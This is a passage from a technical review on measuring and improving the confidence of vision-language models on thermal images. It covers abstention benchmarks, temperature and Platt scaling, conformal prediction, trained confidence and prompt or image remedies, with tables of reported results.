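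A tester can choose a confidence threshold by plotting selective risk, the share of the model's answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions it answers. *EVADE* (2026) uses both measures for medical images. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk. If the risk stays the same as coverage falls, the confidence score doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones.

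### Doubt that the model doesn't express

Pramono and colleagues built the largest paired test covered here, with 1,404 pairs, but it uses simulated physics videos, not thermal images. In half of the pairs, the unanswerable version hides the outcome behind a wall or stops the video too early to show it. In the other half, the video is complete but the question is faulty, for example because it asks about a ball that doesn't exist.

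The test covered 16 models, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows the change for five models. Each figure is an average over four groups of questions, so the scores don't exactly match the formula.

| Model | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
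| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning budget | 30% → 86% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 0.197 → 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |

The best score with the plain prompt was 0.292. The extra sentence helped the large models a great deal and hardly affected their accuracy, so they must already have been able to recognize many of the unanswerable videos. It helped the small models much less, and Gemma began to decline a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

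Pramono and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden states for one group of questions and tested it on another. Its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 over 12 combinations of training and test groups. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best layer of the model for each combination. The results were similar when they excluded the unanswerable questions that the model had declined to answer. For a comparable measurement on photographs with a small Qwen2.5-VL model, He and Chen report an AUROC of 0.90.

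To test whether this internal signal affects the answer, Pramono and colleagues strengthened it while Qwen3-VL processed answerable videos. The model's rate of declining rose only from 0% to 1% with the plain prompt, but from 11% to 54% with the prompt that allowed "I don't know". For this model, the signal evidently has little effect unless the prompt permits declining, although another model, LLaVA-Video, declined more often with either prompt.

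Reasoning before answering doesn't always make a model more likely to decline. The largest Qwen3-VL model with reasoning declined less often than the version without it. Of the reasoning traces examined for its unjustified answers, 24% contained expressions of doubt, but the model still answered.

All 16 models declined faulty questions more often than questions with missing visual evidence, typically by a factor of about four. This matters for the thermal pairs because a model can reject the jacket question from the words alone if the prompt mentions that the image is thermal, while the bare-pipe question requires it to detect something in the picture.

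### Doubt that isn't there

Allowing a model to decline can't help if the model doesn't recognise the problem with the image. In work later published in a journal as *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), Wang and Nalisnick asked models to sort 1,000 photographs into ten everyday categories, such as "cat" and "truck", while degrading the photographs with noise or blur. Accuracy fell as the damage increased. When the prompt allowed "unknown", the models rejected more of the badly damaged images and were much more accurate on the rest, in several cases nearly perfect.

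The same approach barely worked on 5,000 images of galaxies. Volunteers had sorted these by shape, and their disagreement showed how ambiguous each image was. The models were less accurate on images that volunteers disagreed about more, but they rarely answered "unknown", and their confidence across repeated answers stayed flat. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to a lack of astronomical knowledge, though they didn't test that explanation by training a model on galaxies. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

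They also propose a way to predict which situation applies without any labelled answers. The model writes 20 short descriptions of the same image, with some randomness in the choice of words. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the tester compares every pair of lists:

caption diversity = 1 − average similarity between two descriptions

If three descriptions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the diversity is 0.2. On damaged photographs, diversity rose with the damage and was higher for images the models rejected. On galaxy images, it stayed flat regardless of how much the volunteers disagreed. Flat diversity on images known to be ambiguous is therefore a sign that prompting a model to abstain won't work.

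For thermal images, this signal covers only part of the problem because it doesn't depend on the question. A thermal image of a jacket may be clear, and 20 descriptions of it may agree, but the image still doesn't show the jacket's colour. The signal is better suited to a blurred figure or an object of uncertain material.

The prompt format also affected how often models rejected images. Qwen 2 rejected 22% of the images that belonged to none of the ten categories when Wang and Nalisnick told it to output only the label, and 92% when it had to describe the image first. The newest models in the study were less sensitive to the prompt format.

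### Which kind of doubt thermal images involve

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for medical images. Either the model fails to register the evidence, or it registers the evidence but still gives the answer that the question makes likely. No study has established which of these happens with thermal images, and it probably differs between the four pairs.

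The jacket and the missing scale look like cases of unexpressed doubt. Most newer models recognise a thermal image. Shrivastava and colleagues also asked whether each image had a colour bar. Half the images had none, and ten open models scored 100% after rounding. Since these models can detect when the bar is missing, a sentence permitting them to decline may be enough to make them do so. This is a guess, because the benchmark measured accuracy and didn't test whether the models would still give a temperature without the bar.

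The pipe and window cases seem closer to the galaxy case, because the model has to recognise the material and know how it behaves in infrared. Recognising the image type isn't enough, as Chung and colleagues' sunlight example shows. When Shrivastava and colleagues added background information to the prompt, Qwen-VL 2.5 got better at recognising thermal images, from 71% to 96% on one collection, but its average error in estimating the temperature at given coordinates grew from 3.65 to 4.22 °C. This test measured accuracy rather than whether the model declines to answer, but it suggests that a sentence in the prompt can't make up for a missing skill.

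Huang and colleagues reported unchanged uncertainty, but that result is inconclusive because accuracy barely changed either. Prompts can also backfire, as the instruction to rely on visual evidence did in Asadi and colleagues' study of missing images.

A tester can find out why the model didn't decline by asking a few extra questions. For the pipe, the tester can first ask, without an image, whether a thermal camera can measure the temperature of polished metal if its emissivity is unknown, and then show the image and ask whether the pipe is bare metal. If the model answers both correctly but still reports 28 °C as the pipe's true temperature, it has the relevant knowledge but isn't using it, so it is worth trying permission to decline or training in when to decline. If it gets the physics wrong or identifies the pipe as painted steel, it needs better information, such as a photograph of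 the pipe or a note of its emissivity.

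## Correcting the confidence after the fact or by training

A tester who finds that a model is overconfident on thermal images can adjust its confidence figures after it answers or retrain it to give better ones. Adjusting the figures takes little computation and works even with closed models. Retraining needs access to the model's weights, but it can change which answers get high confidence. Researchers have tried both on photographs, diagrams and medical images, but apparently not on thermal images. X-ray and other medical images are the closest case with good measurements.

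### Rescaling the numbers

A model computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. In temperature scaling, the tester divides every score by the same number T before the conversion. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, then

P(answer k) = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

Dividing the model's answer scores by T = 1 changes nothing. A larger T moves the probabilities closer together, which lowers an overconfident model's confidence. Using questions with known answers, the tester chooses the T that minimizes the average negative log probability of the right answer. The highest-scoring answer still ranks first after the division, so accuracy stays the same.

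If the model gives only a percentage c, the tester can convert it to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divide by the temperature T and convert the result back to a percentage. For example, a confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. With T = 2, the log-odds fall to 1.47, or a confidence of 81%.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b)))

It works on any confidence figure, including the share of repeated answers that agree.

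The earlier example of a test with 200 thermal questions illustrates what these corrections can do. Besides the 120 answers at 95% confidence, suppose the model gave 60 at 80% and 20 at 65%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 78 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 57% | 59% |
| 65% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 53% | 52% |

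To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester multiplies each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by the group's share of the answers, then adds up the results. Before correction, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.255. Temperature scaling, with a best-fitting T of about 4.6, lowers it to 0.014, and Platt scaling lowers it to 0.007. Histogram binning uses no fitted formula and replaces each stated confidence with the share of right answers in its group, so 95%, 80% and 65% become 65%, 60% and 50%. This brings the ECE on these data to exactly zero.

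None of these corrections makes the errors easier to find, because all three keep the groups in the same order. The 124 right answers and 76 wrong ones form 9,424 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,012 pairs, and the two are tied in 4,240. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than chance, both before and after correction. A user who has time to check only the 20 least confident answers will find 10 errors and miss the other 66 in either case.

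A tester could even assign 62% confidence to every answer. The ECE would again be zero, because 62% of all the answers are right, but the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. A low ECE after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that the confidence helps a user decide which readings to check.

Accurate confidence scores can still prevent bad decisions. With the earlier penalty of nine points for a wrong answer, the uncorrected model lost 300 points. After the correction, its confidence would always be below the 90% threshold, so it would decline every question and lose no points.

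The zero also overstates how well the correction works, because the tester fitted and tested it on the same 200 questions. Only 20 answers had 65% confidence, so the 50% accuracy in that group has a margin of error of about 22 points. The corrected confidence figures would be somewhat off on new questions.

### Medical images: size, prompts and Platt scaling

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They pooled 2,012 questions about 799 images from three collections. The images include X-ray, CT and MRI scans, so the results aren't specific to X-rays. For their main results, they asked each question 20 times and used the share of answers that agreed as the measure of confidence.

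All eight models were overconfident. The table shows accuracy and average confidence for the two families that they tested in three sizes.

| Model | Yes/no accuracy | Yes/no confidence | Open accuracy | Open confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 74.0% | 96.4% | 47.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 76.6% | 98.0% | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.9% | 99.1% | 58.6% | 93.6% |
| InternVL3 2B | 69.6% | 85.7% | 48.4% | 73.2% |
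| InternVL3 8B | 78.2% | 91.0% | 53.7% | 76.1% |
| InternVL3 38B | 77.5% | 84.2% | 43.6% | 73.0% |

Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated. In 15 comparisons between a model and the next size up in its family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider on open questions than on yes/no questions, so a confidence correction based on yes/no questions about thermal images may not fit open ones.

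A second language model judged the open answers. In a sample checked by a human expert, it rejected 19 of the 77 answers the expert considered acceptable. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the overall rate of wrong rejections is probably lower, but they may still account for some of the apparent overconfidence on open questions. Overconfidence also appears on the yes/no questions, where scoring doesn't depend on judging an answer's wording.

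Byun and colleagues also tried several ways of prompting models to state their confidence. They asked models to reason first, warned them of punishment for confident errors, and had them choose phrases such as "highly likely". None of these helped consistently. The best prompt for open questions asked for three guesses with a probability for each. It lowered the ECE of InternVL3 8B from 0.353 to 0.140, but raised that of Qwen3-VL 8B from 0.363 to 0.420.

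Platt scaling did much better. Averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes/no questions. The three-guess prompt lowered the average for open questions only to 0.356. The researchers fitted the correction on some of the questions and tested it on others, so the gain doesn't come from reusing the same data. But both sets of questions came from the same pool, which is the easiest case for any correction.

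Another measure of calibration error, which sorts answers into equal-sized groups, stayed at about 0.10 after Platt scaling. ECE can be lower than this when most of the corrected confidence scores are close together. Part of the remaining error may be noise, since each round of testing covered only about 134 yes/no questions or 268 open ones.

As in the thermal example, Platt scaling did not change the ranking of answers by confidence. On open questions, the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL 8B had an AUROC of 0.710 both before and after scaling.

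### Adding a second signal

To improve the ranking, a correction needs information that the confidence figure doesn't contain. Byun and colleagues used a score for how likely the answer is to be a hallucination, meaning that it doesn't rest on the image. Their method, hallucination-aware calibration, works as follows:

1. Ask the question ten times about the original image and ten times about a slightly altered copy.
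2. Group the answers by meaning and compare how they are distributed in the two sets.
3. Compute a hallucination score h from the entropy of a distribution that contrasts the two. A higher score suggests that the image supports the answer less.
4. Combine h with the confidence c in an extended form of Platt scaling:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b × h + d)))

The numbers a, b and d are fitted on questions with known answers. In all 160 fits, b was zero or negative, so a higher hallucination score never raised the confidence.

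Suppose that a = 2, b = −1.5 and d = −1. An answer with 95% confidence gets a corrected confidence of 65% if its hallucination score is 0.2, but 29% if its score is 1.2. An answer with 80% confidence and a score of 0.2 gets 57%, so it now ranks above the 95% answer with a score of 1.2.

The AUROC on open questions rose by an average of 7.3 points across all eight models. For InternVL3 8B's stated confidence, it rose from 0.614 to 0.742. Calibration error fell about as much as with ordinary Platt scaling.

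The results on yes/no questions were mixed, and the AUROC of LLaVA-NeXT 7B's stated confidence fell slightly, from 0.558 to 0.547. For these questions, the difference between a model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" was a more useful second signal than the hallucination score. Using it instead raised the AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.063 for InternVL3 8B.

The method could help with thermal images when a model answers 37 °C for every forehead without reading the colour bar. But it depends on the answers varying in a useful way, and a fixed answer may not vary at all. Like other methods that alter the image, it would probably miss the error with the polished pump and the painted motor. The extra runs take about as much computation as asking each question 20 more times.

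### Chest X-rays on their own

In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,638 experiments on photographs of the retina, microscope images of tissue, and chest X-rays. Of these, only the X-rays record something other than visible light.

Sharifdeen and colleagues tested classifiers built like CLIP, which choose the best-matching label for an image. They tuned each classifier on one collection with 16 labelled examples per class, then measured its calibration on that collection and on others. The results may not apply to VLMs that write answers instead of choosing labels.

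For X-rays, they tuned two medical classifiers on RSNA18, a pneumonia dataset, and also tested them on COVIDX, a COVID-19 dataset. The table compares three versions of each classifier. The score-range method keeps the classifier's scores in line with the range they had before tuning. The margin method, which the researchers developed, trains the classifier to score the right label further above the others while keeping the size of that lead similar across images.

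| Classifier | Correction | RSNA18 accuracy | RSNA18 ECE | COVIDX accuracy | COVIDX ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | none | 65.8% | 0.240 | 79.2% | 0.290 |
| MedCLIP | score range | 66.0% | 0.242 | 79.0% | 0.289 |
| MedCLIP | margin | 65.8% | 0.200 | 79.2% | 0.280 |
| BioMedCLIP | none | 73.6% | 0.078 | 74.6% | 0.090 |
| BioMedCLIP | score range | 72.9% | 0.074 | 73.6% | 0.104 |
| BioMedCLIP | margin | 73.7% | 0.057 | 78.8% | 0.080 |

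The margin method had the lowest ECE throughout, but much of its advantage disappeared on the new collection. For MedCLIP, the improvement shrank from 0.040 to 0.010. The score-range method slightly improved BioMedCLIP's calibration on RSNA18 but worsened it on COVIDX. Both collections contain chest X-rays, so moving between them is a small change compared with moving from photographs to thermal images.

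MedCLIP was 13 points more accurate on COVIDX than on RSNA18, but its calibration was worse, with a higher ECE. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and Sharifdeen and colleagues found that most of their classifiers were underconfident. A remedy designed for underconfidence could make an overconfident VLM worse. The margin method raised the ECE of two tissue classifiers that tended to be overconfident.

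The researchers also ranked the correction methods by ECE on the collection used for tuning and again on each new one. Across 30 comparisons, the rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This is weak evidence about X-rays because the design implies that only two of the comparisons involved them, while 24 involved retinas and four involved tissue.

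### From photographs to thermal images

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) reported more encouraging results in an earlier study of CLIP-style models, *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*. Temperature scaling improved calibration even when they fitted it on one kind of data and used it on another, and a very small set of labelled examples was enough to fit it.

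The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a correction can help on two collections even if a different one would have helped more on the second. Tu and colleagues mainly tested whether temperature scaling was better than no correction, while Sharifdeen and colleagues compared rankings to see whether the best method on one collection was also the best on another. Tu and colleagues also studied models that choose among labels, so their result doesn't show that a correction fitted on photographs will work when a VLM reads temperatures from thermal images.

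Rescaling could fail when a model handles both photographs and thermal images, because the formula uses only the confidence figure and so adjusts a 90% the same way on either. The earlier model reports 90% confidence on both but is right on 90% of photographs and only 60% of thermal images. A correction fitted on photographs would leave its confidence at 90% on both, while one fitted on thermal images would lower it to 60% on photographs too.

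A tester who works with both kinds of image therefore needs a separate correction for each. The thermal questions used for fitting should resemble those that users will ask, including the palettes, materials and answer formats. Byun and colleagues found that their hallucination-aware correction worked fairly well when fitted on one of their three medical collections and used on another, but they did not test a correction fitted on ordinary photographs.

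The number of labelled thermal images a tester needs depends on the precision required. With hallucination-aware calibration, 10 to 25 examples gave most of the benefit in the medical study, and the results stabilised at around 100 to 200. The example with 200 thermal questions suggests a similar pattern. If the tester fitted T on 25 questions with the same proportions, the corrected value for 95% confidence would usually fall between 41% and 84%. With 200 questions, the range would be 57% to 73%. Even 25 questions would usually be enough to show that 95% is much too high, but not to distinguish a model that is right half the time from one that is right three quarters of the time.

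### Giving a range or a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a range or a set that contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For temperature readings, the tester does the following:

1. Collect n thermal questions with known answers that the tester has not used to train or adjust the model.
2. Record the size of the model's error on each one.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and find the one in position k, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Call this error q.
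4. For each new image, report the model's reading plus or minus q.

With 99 questions, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 °C and the model reads a new forehead as 36 °C, the reported range is 32–40 °C. The user can see that this range is too wide to detect a fever.

The method guarantees that

P(true value is in the range) ≥ 0.9

This holds for any model, however inaccurate or overconfident, because the error on the new image is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors (the 99 old ones and the new one). The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%. If the model's readings are inaccurate, the range becomes wider.

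For questions with fixed options, the tester defines the error as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct answer. The set for a new question then contains every option whose error, calculated the same way, is at most q. In the comparison of the two machines, the model gave "right" 92% and "left" 8%, so their errors are 0.08 and 0.92. If q is 0.95, the set contains both options, which means the model's answer is too uncertain to rule either out. If q is 0.80, the set contains only "right", which is the wrong answer here.

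The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the old questions and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. Random draws from the same source meet this condition, but photographs followed by thermal images don't. Suppose a tester calibrates the method on photographs, where the model is right 90% of the time, and ends up with one answer in every set. If the model is right only 60% of the time on thermal images, the one-answer sets for those images would contain the right answer 60% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

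The condition can also fail within thermal imaging. A hundred frames from one video show almost the same scene, so they can't represent the scenes a user will see later. A new camera, a different gain setting or a change from indoor to outdoor use would also make the old errors an unreliable guide to the new ones.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all images. If four fifths of the objects are painted and the rest are bare metal, the ranges could contain the true value 97.5% of the time for paint and only 60% for metal, and the overall rate would still be 90%. A tester who can identify the material can compute a separate q for each group. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. For any one set of 99 questions, the actual rate will usually be between 83% and 95%.

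The guarantee applies only to the values the tester treats as true during calibration. If those are the camera's stored temperatures, as in ThermEval, a range of 24–32 °C could contain the camera's reading of the polished pump even though the metal is at 80 °C.

### Training the model to report better confidence

Rescaling and conformal prediction leave the model as it is. *VL-Calibration* (April 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, v. It then reasons toward an answer and rates its confidence in the reasoning, r. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

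confidence = 2 × v × r / (v + r)

If v is 0.3 and r is 0.9, the result is 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.60. The lower value has more influence, which makes sense because good reasoning can't make up for misreading the image.

The reward has a part for a right answer and two penalties. One penalty is the squared difference between the overall confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

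p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c² = (c − p)² + p × (1 − p)

This is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

The other penalty applies to v, but the training data don't label descriptions as correct or incorrect. The method therefore estimates visual certainty from the model's own behaviour. It hides 80% of the image at random and measures how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. It also measures the entropy of those probabilities when the full image is visible. The estimate is high if the description depends strongly on the image and the entropy is low.

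Researchers trained Qwen3-VL 8B and other models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The 8B model's average ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071, compared with 0.171 for the best competing method. Its AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.764, which rescaling can't achieve. Accuracy also rose, from 61.0% to 76.1%. Part of the drop in ECE comes from this higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often needs less correction.

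The improvement varied between benchmarks. After training, ECE was 0.033 on the benchmark from the same source as the training questions. On MMMU-Pro, it fell from 0.518 to 0.220. None of the benchmarks was specifically about thermal images, which could differ more from the training data.

The estimate of visual certainty could also fail on thermal images. If a model mistakes emitted heat for reflected sunlight, its description still depends on the image, and the model may be quite sure of the words. The wrong description would then score highly for visual certainty. The penalty would encourage high visual confidence, and only the penalty for wrong answers would counteract it.

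### What the trained confidence responds to

Yang and colleagues (September 2026) later measured an ECE of 0.081 for the trained 8B model, which broadly confirms the improvement. But they argue that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on easy and hard questions, without checking whether it has read a particular image correctly. Their tests with replaced image descriptions, described earlier, support this.

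They also hid parts of the model's own reasoning before it stated its confidence. In the 4B models, confidence declined slightly as they hid up to 75% of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. To summarise this effect, they use the difference

average confidence with the reasoning visible − average confidence with it hidden

A value near zero means that access to the text makes little difference to average confidence. The trained 8B model had a negative value, so its average confidence was higher when it couldn't use its reasoning.

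This is good evidence that the confidence doesn't depend on the written reasoning as one would hope. It doesn't prove that the model ignores the image, because the model could still have judged the image directly when the text was hidden, with the question also available. The difference also compares averages, so it could be zero even if hiding the text raised the confidence in half of the answers and lowered it in the other half. The trained confidence was still useful, since its AUROC in the original study was well above chance.

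For thermal images, the model might have learned which questions are usually easy and base its confidence on their wording. It could then give 90% confidence to its answers to two similarly simple questions, "Which person is on the left?" and "Which person is warmer?", even if it finds the person on the left almost every time and is close to guessing about the temperature. A tester can check for this by asking the same question about thermal images that the model reads well and badly, then comparing its confidence.

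### Linking confidence to the quality of the image

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, train models by comparing answers instead of aiming for a particular percentage. The model answers each question eight times. If one answer is right and another wrong, the right one should have higher confidence by at least 0.05. The penalty for each such pair is

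max(0, 0.05 − (confidence in the right answer − confidence in the wrong answer))

If the model is 80% confident in the right answer and 90% in the wrong one, the penalty is 0.15. The penalty is zero once the right answer is at least five percentage points ahead.

A second penalty compares a clean image with a damaged copy of the same image:

max(0, confidence on the damaged copy − confidence on the clean image + m + α × s)

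Here s is the severity of the damage, from 0 to 1, and m and α set how far confidence must fall. If m is 0.05, α is 0.2 and s is 0.4, confidence on the damaged copy must be at least 0.13 lower to avoid a penalty. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is only 0.05, so the penalty is 0.08.

Cui and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and one InternVL-3.5 model using eight types of artificial image damage. They then tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with images ranging from clean to severely damaged. The first penalty mainly improved accuracy, and the second mainly improved calibration. Using both penalties gave the best calibration for all three models.

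The second penalty pushes the model to be less confident on every damaged copy, even if the damage doesn't affect the answer. A little noise in a picture of a cat doesn't make the cat harder to recognise, so a calibrated model would be just as confident. Setting m or α too high could therefore make the model underconfident on images that it can still recognise correctly.

Thermal images pose a different difficulty because they can be sharp and still lack the information needed to answer the question. A model trained to lower its confidence on noisy or blurred images gets no such cue from a clear thermal image of a polished pump. The ambiguous galaxy images posed a similar problem.

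A tester could adapt the penalty by replacing the damaged copies with image pairs from the abstention test, such as the metal pipe with and without tape. The model would then have to be less confident about the bare pipe. Cui and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the model can learn to recognise when evidence is missing for pipes and scenes outside the training set.

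## Improving the reading itself

A model that misreads fewer thermal images produces fewer errors that someone could trust. Methods for reducing these errors range from adding a sentence to the prompt to training on a very large set of infrared images. Studies of these methods mostly measured accuracy. One study also had language models compare statements of uncertainty, but that does not measure calibration.

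### Adding context to the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what kind of image it has received. Shrivastava and colleagues asked four models the ThermEval questions, first with a short prompt and then with one that added background information about the type of image. The table shows the change for three of them. The counting and temperature figures are average errors, measured in people and °C respectively.

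| Task | InternVL 3, 14 billion | MiniCPM | Qwen-VL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell thermal images from photographs | 96% → 97% | 95% → 96% | 71% → 96% |
| Count people | 2.70 → 2.53 | 3.70 → 2.90 | 3.78 → 3.20 |
| Temperature at a marked point | 5.28 → 4.30 | 6.32 → 5.95 | 4.75 → 4.46 |
| Temperature at given coordinates | 3.48 → 4.12 | 4.00 → 4.85 | 3.65 → 4.22 |
| Body part, 2 ft from the camera | 1.01 → 2.04 | 2.15 → 2.45 | 1.05 → 1.63 |

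Qwen-VL 2.5 gained 25 points at recognising thermal images with the longer prompt. But it scored 99% in the study's main results, so the longer prompt may only have made up for a badly worded short one.

The effect of the added context on temperature readings is hard to explain. With it, all three models improved when an arrow marked the pixel but got worse when the question gave the pixel's coordinates, although both tasks ask for the temperature of a single pixel. For body parts at 2, 6 and 10 ft, the context increased all three models' errors at every distance. The fourth model, BLIP-2, had identical average errors on body parts with and without the added context, so it may have given the same answers both times.

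Zhang and colleagues tried a similar hint, a brief description of what infrared images show, on IF-Bench. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose only from 71.1% to 71.2%. Its score on identifying heat patterns rose from 58.9% to 62.5%, and on explaining them from 88.6% to 93.0%, but its score on locating objects fell from 60.3% to 55.1%. The hint is therefore worth trying for questions about heat, but not for questions about position.

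When Huang and colleagues gave 11 models a short hint about infrared images, the models' explanations cited heat slightly more (the thermal-grounding score rose from 1.441 to 1.515 out of 3), but average accuracy did not improve (71.6% before the hint and 71.4% after). None of these prompt tests reports whether the models' confidence changed.

### Recolouring the image

A tester can also change how the image looks. VLM-IRIS, the method in *Vision-Language Models for Infrared Industrial Sensing in Additive Manufacturing Scene Description*, uses a thermal camera above a 3D printer to check whether a printed part is on the build plate. Half of the 200 test images had a part on the plate. The plate was at about 85 °C in some images and about 34 °C in others.

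CLIP makes the decision without any training on thermal images:

1. The software crops the image to the area of interest and gives each thermal value a colour from the magma palette.
2. CLIP converts the recoloured image into a list of numbers.
3. CLIP also converts several sentences that describe a plate with a part, and several that describe an empty plate. The software averages the lists for each group, so the result depends less on the wording of any one sentence.
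4. The software compares the image's list with the two averages and chooses the group with the more similar one.

The researchers also tried grey and the viridis palette. They report high accuracy, with magma and averaged sentences as the best combination. This fits the palette test in ThermEval, where some models recognised magma images far more reliably than grey ones.

Recolouring takes almost no effort, but it adds no information. If the part had cooled to the plate's temperature and had the same emissivity, no palette could reveal it. The method would still output "present" or "absent", because it has no third option and gives no probability that its answer is right. The task also requires only a contrast between part and plate, so success is weak evidence that a model can read temperatures.

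### Adding a generated photograph

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called generative visual prompting, or GenViP. An image-editing model converts the infrared image into an artificial colour photograph of the same scene. The VLM then receives both pictures, along with the hint about infrared images. The VLM needs no training, but the researchers trained the image editor on 50,000 matched pairs of photographs and thermal images.

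The table shows IF-Bench scores without and with GenViP. The last column covers only questions about identifying heat patterns, such as which area is hottest.

| Model | Average score | Heat patterns |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 1 billion | 56.6% → 60.8% | 40.0% → 34.3% |
| InternVL3.5, 2 billion, with reasoning | 65.5% → 67.9% | 58.9% → 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 66.0% → 70.8% | 48.9% → 51.3% |
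| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 67.4% → 70.7% | 58.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 71.1% → 74.2% | 58.9% → 60.4% |
| GLM-4.1V, 9 billion | 77.2% → 79.1% | 69.3% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 78.8% → 80.3% | 68.6% → 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 83.7% → 84.4% | 71.6% → 74.1% |

The largest gain in average score was 4.8 points, which the paper reports as a 7% relative gain. The largest model gained only 0.7 points. All three InternVL3.5 models improved on average but got worse at identifying heat patterns, so a user who chose a remedy by average score alone would make these models worse at that task.

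Even where the heat-pattern score rose, the generated picture may not be the reason. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. With the infrared image and the hint, the model scored 62.5% on heat patterns, and adding the generated picture lowered this to 60.4%. That drop is about one and a half of the 70 heat-pattern questions, so it could be chance. The picture helped more with recognising shapes. Without the hint, it raised the score from 42.7% to 49.3% on counting objects and from 74.0% to 80.4% on recognising actions.

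Converting a thermal image into a photograph can also introduce errors. Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Thermo-VL* that this can invent visible-looking details and suppress information that ordinary photographs don't contain. The jacket question from the abstention test shows how this could cause overconfidence. A thermal image doesn't show the jacket's colour, but the image editor has to give it one. If the generated jacket is blue, the VLM is likely to answer "blue". Asking it ten times would not reveal the problem, because all ten answers would be based on the same generated photograph.

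For most questions, keeping the infrared image seems to limit the harm from adding a generated one. When Huang and colleagues replaced the infrared image with the generated one, the average thermal-grounding score fell by almost half. When they supplied both, it fell only from 1.441 to 1.344, while average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 73.1% and the share of correct answers with grounded explanations rose from 63.1% to 66.3%. These figures don't cover the jacket case, because the reviewers of IF-Bench removed questions that the infrared image couldn't answer.

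A tester could use GenViP to generate several colour pictures of the same scene, with some randomness in each. If the jacket is blue in one and red in another, the model's answers about its colour should disagree, and the measured confidence should fall. This idea is untested, and it would fail if the editor always made jackets the same colour. Zhang and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the answers, so GenViP's effect on confidence is unknown.

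### Rewriting the explanation

Thermal-Grounded Feedback, by Huang and colleagues, leaves the answer alone and tries to improve the reasons given for it. It needs no training, but it takes several extra steps for each answer:

1. A judge checks whether the explanation uses heat evidence, names an object and its place in the image, relies on colour or texture, and states a suitable degree of uncertainty.
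2. Four sets of instructions each address one of these faults. One of them asks for more cautious wording where the thermal evidence is thin.
3. A reviser rewrites the explanation, the list of evidence and the statement of uncertainty. The answer stays the same.
4. A selector compares the new version with the earlier ones and keeps the best.

The process repeats, up to a maximum number of rounds, until the explanation passes every check. Huang and colleagues tested it on 200 questions with four small models, which received both the infrared image and the generated colour picture. The share of correct answers with grounded explanations rose from 0.875 to 0.939.

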